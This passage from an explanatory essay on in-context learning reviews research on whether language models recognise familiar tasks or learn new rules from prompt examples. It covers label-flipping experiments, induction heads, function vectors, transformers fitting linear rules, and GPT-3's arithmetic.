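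In Pan and colleagues' experiments, larger models have an advantage mainly when they need to connect each input with its label. This supports Brown and colleagues' claim that larger models are better at using examples. Brown and colleagues' own evidence was that the gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores widened as models grew, but this could have happened because larger models were better at the tasks themselves.

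However, performance with random labels measures task location only if the model ignores the labels. A larger model might be better at classifying sentiment but also more easily misled by wrong labels, and the two effects could cancel out, keeping performance flat as size increases. So the results don't establish that task location stops improving with size.

GPT-3's success with numbers as labels is compatible with its failure on flipped labels. Both tasks require it to attach a new name to a category, but flipped labels also require it to suppress a strong association between "positive" and praise.

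Later work has kept the distinction between task recognition and task learning. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities during pretraining and found that they compete. The more they competed, the worse the model was at in-context learning overall. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, studied both abilities in newer models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and linked them to different attention heads.

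### Changes in confidence

Accuracy can miss the effect of wrong labels because it depends only on which answer the model ranks first. Suppose random labels lower the probability of the correct answer, "positive", from 95% to 60%. The model still gives the same answer, so its accuracy doesn't change. But the log likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, falls by 0.46.

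Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured how random labels affected the average log likelihood of LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models. On film reviews, random labels lowered it by 0.51 for the largest LLaMA-2 model, which did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. The effect also grew with model size and the number of examples, which helps explain why Min and colleagues saw so little of it. They used at most 16 examples, and GPT-3 was their only model above 20 billion parameters.

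Kossen and colleagues found that models given examples with flipped labels predicted the flipped labels more accurately than chance. They found no support for Jerry Wei and colleagues' claim that small models don't change their predictions when labels are flipped. But the models' predictions remained less certain than with normal labels, and this difference stopped shrinking as examples filled the context window. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but didn't remove the difference.

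They also switched between normal and flipped labels halfway through a prompt. After seeing equal numbers of each kind of example, the models favoured the more recent rule. An idealised learner would treat all the examples equally, but preferring the recent ones is reasonable if the rule has changed.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a language model learned from examples to use flipped labels for the sentiment of financial news. It needed substantially more examples than it did to take on a persona, so the old associations only slowed it down. Kossen and colleagues went too far in concluding that examples can't overcome the preferences a model acquires in pretraining, because their evidence only covers what fits into the context windows of the models they tested.

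### Later tests of flipped labels

Most of the 2022 and 2023 results come from models without instruction training, and all of them predate reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Researchers have since repeated the flipped-label test on other models, with mixed results.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small language models can't flip their labels to match the examples. When the examples had flipped labels, 51.6% of predictions on one set of film reviews matched the flipped label, and 52.6% did on another. This is about what guessing would give, and is similar to how the original GPT-3 behaved. The paper also emphasizes that no prediction matched both the true label and the flipped one, but this appears to be true by definition, because the two labels are opposites.

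*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested could learn flipped labels, including two with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. Models built on self-attention, the mechanism used in transformers, gained the most from additional examples. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a model that relies on what it learned in training starts out wrong on most flipped questions, and its score can rise considerably if its answers merely become random.

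### Familiar categories and unfamiliar rules

A model that follows flipped labels perfectly has learned very little from the examples. It can already tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, so it only has to learn which label goes with which category. There are two possible pairings, and a single clear example is enough to show which one applies.

Meaningless labels make the task harder because the model has to identify which property separates the "foo" reviews from the "bar" reviews. It might be sentiment, length or whether the review mentions the actors. Suppose a model can already detect a thousand such properties. Either value of each property could be "foo", so there are 2,000 possible rules. If each example rules out half of the remaining rules, 11 examples are enough to find the right one. With a million properties, it would take 21. A model could therefore succeed after 16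 or 32 examples by choosing among properties it could already detect.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, writing that large models may map the patterns in the examples back to concepts from pretraining, which could be called "an advanced form of 'task recognition'". Their results also fit it, since accuracy with meaningless labels rose more steeply for sentiment than for the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, distinguish between identifying a familiar routine, composing known relations and teaching an unfamiliar rule. Labelling favourable reviews "foo" is a new convention, but it doesn't require an unfamiliar rule for judging them.

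Kossen and colleagues also took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models which of the two had written each one. The messages couldn't have been in the training text, yet all but one of the models did better than guessing. Those models had learned something new about the two people, perhaps using familiar cues such as punctuation or favourite topics.

Jerry Wei and colleagues tested models on lists of 16 numbers, divided into two classes by whether a hidden linear formula put them above a threshold. With 16 examples of each class, OpenAI's largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points, while smaller versions beat it by at most 9. The classes don't match any familiar category, but the model may not have worked out the formula, since comparing a new list with the average of each class would also beat guessing.

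In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on unfamiliar data on a much larger scale, with nine formal tasks and 1.89 million predictions from each model. One task was to decide whether a string contained a certain sequence of letters, and another was to decide whether one string was the reverse of another. The prompts contained up to 100 examples.

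Average accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 examples. With that many, prompts with random words as instructions did nearly as well as prompts with sensible ones, so the models must have been relying mostly on the examples. But their accuracy fell when the test items differed more from the examples, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy on closely related tasks differed by as much as 31 points. Simple methods such as decision trees beat the models' average on half of the tasks.

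de Wynter concluded that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. The standard here is demanding: the learner's error must stay low even when the new items come from a different distribution than the examples. The usual mathematical definition of learning lets both come from the same distribution. A model can fail the stricter test and still have learned a rule that works on items like those it saw.

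The study left out reasoning models because experimenters can't control the models' chain of thought. Most of the label experiments scored only the next token, but a reasoning model can propose a rule, check it against every example and try another. The experiments' findings about which model sizes can learn from labels may therefore not apply to reasoning models.

Label tests are also limited because recognising a right answer can be much easier than producing one. In two of de Wynter's tasks, both about purchases from a vending machine, the model had to judge whether a stated final balance was correct or calculate the balance itself. According to Joshua Berkowitz's summary of the study, *Is In-Context Learning - Learning?* (2025), average accuracy was in the 80s on the first task and peaked at about 16% on the second. Guessing accounts for some of this difference, since it gives 50% on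 a yes-or-no question and almost nothing on a calculation. But to score 80% on the yes-or-no questions, the models would still have to solve 60% of them and guess the rest, and 60% is far above 16%.

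## What happens inside the model when it reads examples

Changing the labels in a prompt shows how a model's answers depend on the examples, but not how the model computes an answer from them. Researchers have also studied this computation directly, in language models and in small networks trained for the purpose.

A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for every token in the prompt. Each layer updates these vectors, partly through attention heads. For each token, a head computes weights for that token and all earlier ones, then adds information from them to the token's vector in proportion to the weights. Only attention heads move information between positions, so anything the model takes from its examples has to reach the answer through them.

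### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that a simple mechanism, the induction head, might account for most in-context learning. If B came after A earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

Suppose a news story introduces someone called Mira Tolland, a later sentence begins with "Mira", and each name is a single token. Two heads in different layers work together:

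1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector for "Tolland" now records that "Mira" came just before.
2. When "Mira" appears again, the induction head, in a later layer, gives most of its weight to tokens whose vectors record a preceding "Mira". In this story that means "Tolland".
3. The head raises the probability that "Tolland" comes next.

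This works even if the two names never occurred together in the training text. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by repeating a random sequence of tokens and checking which heads find the right token the second time and make it more probable. A model with induction heads therefore learns from its prompt which token followed which, but training has already fixed the rule that whatever followed a token before will follow it again.

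The 2022 paper "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Until they had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, most of the models gave the right token less than 1.2 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, an improvement of under 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm). By 5 billion tokens the ratio had jumped to about 1.5, or 0.4 nats, where it stayed. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it, formed during this jump.

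Induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning suddenly improves, so researchers tested whether one causes the other. Ordinary one-layer transformers never showed the sudden improvement, and they can't form induction heads because the mechanism needs two heads in sequence. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could also use the preceding token, one-layer models did show the improvement, and larger models showed it earlier than before. The researchers also disabled induction heads in small trained models, and in those made only of attention layers, nearly all the in-context learning disappeared.

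The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues didn't disable heads in their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and they describe the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning there as correlational. In the largest model, they did find induction heads that matched by meaning as well as by exact token. One helped to translate between English, French and German. Another worked on lines built from a few templates, such as a month followed by an animal, each line labeled with a number. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the same type.

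This looser matching could explain some few-shot results. For example, a model could classify a film review by finding similar reviews in the prompt and copying their labels, even if those labels were flipped. It would be learning from the examples, but its ability to tell which reviews are similar would come from pretraining.

The improvement of 0.4 nats was about the same in models of very different sizes, which fits poorly with GPT-3, where larger models benefited more from examples. Olsson and colleagues point out that the same gain is harder to achieve for a model that already predicts well. Their measure may also capture something other than few-shot learning, as later experiments on a second kind of head suggest.

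### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model condenses its examples into a single vector. Take a prompt that shows how to form plurals:

`cat → cats, house → houses, river →`

They ran the model on such a prompt and saved the vector for the last arrow at one of the middle layers. The final word was a dummy, so the saved vector couldn't contain the answer for the word they tested next. They then gave the model only a new word and an arrow, with no examples, and replaced the arrow's vector at that layer with the saved one. If the model produces the plural of the new word, the information that the task is to form plurals must have come from the saved vector.

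Across 18 simple tasks and seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples. Without examples or the vector, the models reached only 10 to 20%. The vector could even override examples still in the prompt. When the examples called for the next letter of the alphabet but the inserted vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time.

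Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced similar vectors to particular attention heads. They ran GPT-J on prompts whose example answers were shuffled, replaced one head's output at a time with its average on correct prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. They chose the ten of GPT-J's 448 heads with the largest effect. The sum of those heads' average outputs for a task is the task's function vector. They repeated this with more heads in larger models, then added the vectors to the models' internal states on prompts that gave no useful examples.

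| Model | No examples | No examples, plus vector | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The figures are averages over six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French translation. They count only questions that the model got right with ten examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When given "When I think of the word X, it usually means", GPT-J almost never answered with the opposite of X, but with the antonym vector it did so 68% of the time.

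These results come close to showing that task location occurs. Todd and colleagues write that a function vector "triggers the execution of a specific procedure" rather than performing the task itself. Adding the vector in the last layers had little effect, which suggests that the layers after the insertion point carry out the task. For Peru, the vector for capital cities causes the model to look up a capital, but the name "Lima" comes from the model's parameters, not from the vector.

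Hendel and colleagues describe the same process as learning. In their notation, S is the set of examples, x is the new input, and the model's answer is approximately

f(x; θ), with θ = A(S)

where A is a "learning algorithm" that turns the examples into a task vector θ, and f applies the rule that θ specifies. The equation doesn't settle whether this is learning or location, which again depends on how wide a range of rules θ can specify. The tasks in both studies were ones that a language model would already know, so they can't show how wide that range is. Todd and colleagues did find that adding two vectors sometimes made a model carry out a combination of their tasks, so the usable vectors aren't simply a list of separate entries.

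How models build these vectors is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination, a kind of weighted average, of the examples in the prompt.

The vectors are also less permanent than the early results might suggest. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, using prompts laid out as questions and answers. A vector taken from the colon just before the answer could transfer the task to a prompt with no examples, but vectors from the other punctuation marks and labels mostly couldn't. A simple classifier could still identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from almost any of these tokens. The models represented the task throughout the prompt, but in a form that could produce an answer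 only when they were about to give one.

For 12 of the 14 tasks, prompts with more examples produced better vectors. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models got much better at these with more examples, but even after 32 examples the vector restored less than half of their accuracy. When a prompt asked for several different tasks in a row, the vector usually covered only the first. So a model sometimes gets more from its examples than the identity of a single task. Li and colleagues replaced just one token's vector at one layer, and the missing information may have been spread over several tokens or layers.

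### Which heads matter for few-shot prompts

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the heads that produce function vectors with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing each one's output with its average, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy sharply. Disabling induction heads also lowered it somewhat, but mostly because some of those heads scored highly as function-vector heads too. When they left the strongest function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters lowered accuracy no more than disabling heads at random.

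The result was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th token with how well it predicts the 50th. There, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. So the jump early in training was real, but it was largely in something other than the few-shot accuracy that the GPT-3 paper reported. Repeating names and phrases that have already come up helps a model continue a long text, but it doesn't help it give the antonym of a new word.

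The two mechanisms seem related. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, and that the reverse never happened. They speculate that simple copying helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism. Function-vector heads also mattered more in larger models, whereas in the smallest model the two kinds were about equally important. This gives some support to the claim that larger models not only contain more knowledge but also use examples differently. But the tasks were again familiar, so the larger models may just have been better at signalling to their later layers which already learned procedure to run.

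### Fitting a rule with fixed parameters

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues generated their own tasks and trained transformers on them from scratch, so they knew exactly which tasks were new to the models.

Each task was a list w of 20 random numbers. An input x was another list of 20 random numbers, and the right answer was

y = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

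A prompt contained a series of inputs with their answers, followed by a new input. Every training prompt used a new w, which the network was not given, so it could only predict the new answer by using the examples. The network had GPT-2's design but only 9.5 million parameters, and its training included no text. This is meta-learning in the older, strict sense, like the exercise with handwritten characters.

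Garg and colleagues compared the trained network with least squares, the standard method for such problems, which finds the w that minimizes the squared errors on the examples. With 20 examples and no noise, least squares recovers w exactly. The network's error was close to that of least squares for any number of examples. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

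The network hadn't memorised the tasks. Its training included 32 million different values of w, but even the closest of these to a new w would give an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained another network on only 10,000 values, the closest would give an error of about 0.5, but the network did about as well as the first. They also trained networks that could learn small decision trees and simple neural networks from examples.

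A network can therefore work out a rule it has never seen without changing its parameters, so fixed parameters don't rule out learning in few-shot prompting. But this network had learned in training that the rule would be linear, and it only had to find 20 numbers. This could be described as locating a task in a continuous space of tasks, but when the space is continuous or very large, locating a rule is much the same as learning it.

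### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how attention could do the fitting. Gradient descent is the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that trains neural networks in the first place. For a linear rule, starting from w = 0, one step of size η on N examples gives

w = (η/N) × Σ yᵢxᵢ

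and the prediction for a new input is then

w · x_new = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_new)

The second formula never needs w as a separate quantity. It adds up the answers from the examples, weighting each by how well its input matches the new one, and an attention head can do exactly that. Suppose the hidden rule is y = 2x and the examples are x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4. For a new input of 3, with η = 0.4, the prediction is

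0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6

which is correct. I chose the step size to make one step enough.

 Most problems need several steps, which a network can take in successive layers.

Attention matches gradient descent exactly only without the softmax, the operation that makes a head's weights positive and add up to one. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single attention layer without it can carry out one step of gradient descent. They then trained such a layer on random linear problems, without specifying a method, and its predictions were almost the same as those of one gradient descent step.

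In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that transformers can also implement ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large values of w. Their trained 16-layer networks agreed much more closely with least squares than with a single step of gradient descent. Shallower networks and noisier data led to different methods. The team also found preliminary evidence that the later layers encode w. Researchers still disagree about the exact algorithm. Goddard and colleagues, whose experiments are described below, cite Fu and others (2024) as arguing that it must be faster than ordinary gradient descent.

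The main objection is that these networks are very unlike GPT-3. They trained only on one family of numerical problems, in a fixed layout, with the examples always following a single rule. Fitting a rule to examples only occasionally helps a model predict web text, and many other abilities help too. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected their findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process". The experiments show that transformers can learn this way and that training can produce such a solution, so the learning account of GPT-3 is possible but not established.

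Even in the toy setting, the learning can be fragile. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear and quadratic rules, but never on a prompt that switched between them. When a test prompt switched from linear to quadratic examples, the more linear examples it contained, the worse the predictions for the quadratic rule were. Additional quadratic examples helped, with diminishing returns. Transformers trained on linear rules first and quadratic ones second recovered fastest, and those trained on the two in random order did worst. Rød and colleagues warn against applying the numbers to large language models.

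### How varied the training tasks must be

A network's training determines whether it learns to fit new rules or only to choose among old ones. Raventós and others (2023) varied the number of different linear rules in the training data. Networks trained on few rules effectively picked among those they had seen, while networks trained on many could solve new ones. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, describe this as a transition from memorisation to generalisation. The same training method can thus produce either location or learning, which is a reason to doubt that either account holds for all language models and all tasks.

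The new rules in that experiment came from the same distribution as the training rules. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested rules from outside it. They treated each linear rule as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained networks only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When that angle was less than about 120 degrees, the networks did well on new rules inside the training range and worse outside it. At larger angles, they did about equally well in every direction, including the one opposite the fixed direction. With noisy answers, the threshold rose to about 135 degrees.

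They also varied the number of training rules from 4 to 2,048, and found three regimes:

- With too few rules, networks failed on new rules even inside the training range.
- With many rules from a narrow range, they solved new ones inside the range only.
- With many rules from a wide range, they solved new ones everywhere.

The thresholds are less impressive than they sound, because in ten dimensions a range of 120 degrees covers about 94% of all directions, and 135 degrees covers over 99%. The networks that generalised to every direction had therefore been trained on rules from nearly every direction. Still, the opposite direction is 60 degrees from the nearest training rule, so the networks weren't just reusing a similar rule from training.

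A second result matters more for the Bayesian version of task location. An ideal Bayesian reasoner gives any rule outside the training range a prior probability of zero, so the best it can do is choose the closest rule inside the range. Goddard and colleagues found that networks did better than this on distant rules once their training range reached 45 degrees, which covers less than 1% of all directions. A zero prior therefore doesn't limit an actual transformer as it does the ideal reasoner. Specialisation also helped when the prompt had only a few examples, where networks with a narrow training range beat least squares because they could rule out most answers in advance.

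More variety in training tasks isn't always better. Letey and colleagues derived a formula for the error of a simplified attention model and found that adding training tasks can make it worse on test tasks that differ from them in structure. The match between training and test tasks also predicted how well ordinary transformers did on linear problems. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, treat selecting a task and generalising to new ones as separate sources of error, and show that reducing one can increase the other. Training distributions with more rare and extreme tasks make it easier to select the right task when conditions change, but they make generalisation worse when training data is limited. Azizian and Hasan interpret the 2025 experiments, including Goddard's, as showing that in-context learning works outside its training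 range only to a limited extent.

Nobody knows how to measure the angle between two language tasks, such as translating a sentence and unscrambling a word, so the thresholds can't show which language tasks GPT-3 could do.

### Separate heads for recognition and learning

Yang and colleagues looked for both location and learning in the same language model. Each possible label, such as "positive" or "negative", corresponds to a direction in the model's internal vector space. They classed an attention head as a recognition head if its output pointed strongly toward the labels as a group, which makes the model answer with a label rather than an unrelated word. They classed a head as a learning head if its output favoured the correct label over the others.

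They then disabled the top 3% of each kind of head in Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using seven classification datasets and eight examples per prompt. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that matched any of the allowed labels, right or wrong, fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, this share fell by only about 10% but accuracy fell by about 30%, so the model still usually gave an allowed label but was much worse at choosing the right one.

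Two further tests changed the prompt. In the first, the letters in the example texts were scrambled, so the examples no longer showed which text went with which label. Disabling the learning heads then made hardly any difference, while disabling the recognition heads still did great damage. In the second, arbitrary tokens replaced the labels. The recognition heads identified for the original labels then mattered much less, while the learning heads mattered as much as before.

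Induction heads overlapped mainly with recognition heads, and disabling either kind had a similar effect. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads hardly mattered in larger models, but only when they left intact the heads that also produced function vectors. Yang and colleagues didn't make a similar exclusion, which may explain why the results seem to conflict.

Adding the recognition heads' output to a prompt with no examples restored most of the few-shot accuracy on classification, as function vectors had done. The learning heads' output helped less on classification, but it helped more when the task was writing short film reviews with a given sentiment, which has no fixed set of answers. Experiments that use only classification may therefore overstate how much of few-shot prompting is recognition.

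The study is good evidence that recognition and learning are separable inside a language model, but what it calls learning is narrower than the kind debated in GPT-3. The learning heads gave more of their weight to the new text, and less to the labels in the examples, than the recognition heads did. This would be expected if they were mostly judging the text's sentiment, a skill from pretraining. The test with arbitrary labels is stronger evidence of learning, but it is limited by its use of familiar categories, as were the earlier experiments with meaningless labels.

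## Arithmetic as a test of computation against memory

Arithmetic can test whether a language model computes anything, because a random sum of long numbers has probably never appeared in print, and a model that had only memorised answers would fail on a sum it had never seen. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random problems of each kind.

The questions were in plain English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and only the exact answer counted. Each few-shot prompt contained 50 solved problems of the same kind. Eight tests covered addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two, three, four or five digits. The other two covered two-digit multiplication and short calculations such as 6+(4*8). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the full-size GPT-3 and, in the last column, for the next-largest model.

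| Test | No examples | One example | 50 examples | 13 billion parameters, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 | 52.4 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 8.4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 | 9.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 | 0.4 |
| Four-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 0.4 |
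| Five-digit addition | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 | 0.1 |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 | 7.1 |
| Short calculations | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 | 10.0 |

Accuracy fell steeply as the numbers got longer, partly because an answer with one wrong digit scored nothing. Model size affected accuracy more than examples did. On nine of the ten tests, GPT-3 with no examples beat the 13-billion-parameter model with 50 examples.

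### The check for memorised sums

GPT-3's perfect score on two-digit addition is weak evidence that it computes the answers. There are only 10,000 possible questions, and small sums are very common on the web, so it could have memorised most of the answers.

There are a million possible three-digit additions. To check for memorisation, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for each three-digit test problem in two forms, such as `556 + 497 =` and `556 plus 497`. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions.

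A search for two exact forms would miss sums written in other ways, such as in columns, in the phrase "the sum of 556 and 497", or in an invoice that ends with a total. But for memorization to explain a score of 80%, the training data would have had to contain about 90 times as many of the test sums in these other forms as the search found. The subtraction results are also evidence against memorization, since GPT-3 did better on three-digit subtraction than on addition even though the search found far fewer of the subtraction problems.

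The case for computation is stronger for longer numbers. There are ten billion five-digit additions, and GPT-3 got 9.3% of a random sample right. To do that from memory, it would have needed hundreds of millions of stored sums, which would have filled several billion tokens of its training text. It must have been combining smaller pieces of knowledge, as people do when they add long numbers using memorised one-digit sums.

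Brown and colleagues also read the wrong answers and often found mistakes such as a missed carry, which they took as a sign that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation. These mistakes are reasonable evidence against a lookup table, which wouldn't be expected to give answers off by exactly ten. But they don't show that GPT-3 added column by column. A model that estimated the size of the answer and worked out the last digit separately could also give 114 instead of 124 for 48 + 76.

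GPT-3's ability to compute was limited. With 50 examples in the prompt, it solved only 21% of problems like 6+(4*8), even though they use single-digit numbers and there are 9,000 of them, fewer than there are two-digit additions. Each problem takes two steps, and GPT-3 had to complete both before writing the answer.

### What 50 solved sums could add

Even if GPT-3 was computing its answers, it may not have learned how from the prompt. Nostalgebraist set out two possibilities in May 2020. One was that GPT-3 had learned ordinary arithmetic, including the meaning of "plus", from its training text, so solved sums in the prompt shouldn't have mattered. The other was that it had a general ability to work out formal rules and used the examples to identify which ones applied. In that case it should also have been able to learn "fake arithmetics", in which the symbols have unusual meanings, but the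 paper didn't test any. He thought such an ability would be remarkable and saw little reason to expect it in a language model.

He also objected that nobody who can add needs 50 examples. He asked what the fiftieth example could rule out that the first 49 had not, and suggested as an answer "trollish formal systems that look like addition 98% of the time".

The two-digit results fit the view that GPT-3 could already add. A single solved sum raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 99.6%, and one sum is too little to learn addition from. The example probably showed GPT-3 that the answer should be a bare number.

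The same effect was much larger in GPT-J. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, asked it to add numbers below 100 to numbers up to 50. It got 1.6% right with no examples, 88.2% with two and 88.6% with sixteen. In 2020, one of the people who raised their forecasts for AI did so because examples had improved GPT-3's arithmetic so much. GPT-J improved far more with just two examples, which can't have taught it to add.

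Longer sums are harder to explain in this way. GPT-3's score with no examples was 77% of its 50-example score for two-digit addition, 43% for three digits, 16% for four and 7% for five. If its only problem without examples had been that it sometimes failed to treat the question as a request for a sum, this percentage should have been about the same at every length, because the wording was always the same. One example was also enough for two-digit sums, while the next 49 raised the score on four-digit addition from 14% to 25.5%.

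So the later examples probably did more than identify the task as addition. They may have discouraged round-number answers, shown how long the answers tend to be, or supplied fragments of sums that GPT-3 could reuse. None of these effects would amount to learning to add, but they would make the fiftieth example more useful than nostalgebraist supposed.

The smaller models sometimes did worse with more examples. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 73.0% with one example and 55.5% with 50, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model fell from 19.6% to 11.9%. These declines count against the claim that the examples were teaching addition. They also fit poorly with a simple account of task location, under which extra examples should at worst make no difference.

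### Hidden operations and common numbers

Razeghi and colleagues ran a mild version of the test nostalgebraist wanted. They replaced "plus" or "times" with #, so GPT-J had to work out the operation from the examples. For example (the numbers here are invented), a prompt might give 41 as the answer to "What is 23 # 18?" and then ask for 35 # 12. One such example rules out multiplication. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

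| Examples | "plus" | # meaning plus | "times" | # meaning times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.2 | 7.8 | 35.9 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 91.4 | 9.8 | 39.2 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 89.6 | 19.8 | 42.9 | 9.4 |
| 16 | 88.6 | 26.2 | 40.9 | 11.0 |

GPT-J could add, but it usually failed to do so when the operation was hidden behind a symbol, even though the examples made it clear that the symbol meant addition. Its accuracy rose with each increase in the number of examples, so the examples did help. GPT-3 was nearly thirty times larger and might have done better.

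GPT-J's training text is public, so Razeghi and colleagues could also count how often each number occurs in it. They ranked the numbers by frequency and calculated

gap = accuracy on the most common tenth − accuracy on the least common tenth

With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J was 78 points more accurate at multiplication with common numbers than with rare ones, and 17 points more accurate at addition. It was over 20 points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23, which appears less often in its training data. Even the rarer numbers appeared there millions of times. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had really learned to multiply would do about equally well with all of these numbers, and that a search for exact matches, like the one in the GPT-3 paper, can't detect an influence as simple as how often a number appears.

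They avoid claiming that frequency causes the difference. Common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easy. A person who knows long multiplication is also more likely to slip on 23 × 17 than on 20 × 10. The gap is good evidence that GPT-J's multiplication was unreliable, but a model can make errors while computing answers rather than recalling them.

The gap disappeared when the rule was simple enough. With 16 examples, GPT-J made no errors converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. It got 57% right when converting years to months, which requires multiplying by 12, and the gap was 59 points.

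### Addition in unusual bases

Changing the number base comes closer to a fake arithmetic. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. The sum 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. A model that adds as if the numbers were in base 10 will answer 62.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four models 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases and told them which base to use. GPT-3.5 scored 100% in base 10 and 6.6% in base 9. Claude 1.3 scored 99.8% and 0.2%. GPT-4 did best, and Wu and colleagues also tested it with examples that spelled out the working. Its scores, in percent, were:

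| Base | Answer only, no examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, one example | Step by step, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 97.3 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 48.1 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 25.7 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 49.1 | 88.7 |

Misunderstanding the instructions doesn't explain the low scores, because GPT-4 was right 90% of the time when Wu and colleagues asked it for the next number after a given one in base 9. Familiarity with the bases explains more, since without examples GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. A model that had learned a general procedure for addition in any base shouldn't have had this much trouble.

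Some of the difference may come from the problems themselves, since sums in base 9 tend to have more digits and base 11 needs an extra symbol. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse in an unfamiliar base if they had to hurry, but could get it right given enough time.

They emphasise that examples don't close the gap, and that the improvement levels off towards 16 examples. But the rise in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4% is large, and the ordinary arithmetic tests showed no such effect. GPT-4 had already learned to add and what base 9 was, but it got most base 9 sums wrong until the prompt contained worked solutions. On the spectrum that Brown and colleagues described, this is a general skill adapted to new conditions, which falls between recognising a task and learning one from nothing. This is evidence about GPT-4, though. GPT-3's paper contains no comparable test, and GPT-3.5's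 much lower scores without examples give little reason to think GPT-3 would have done well.

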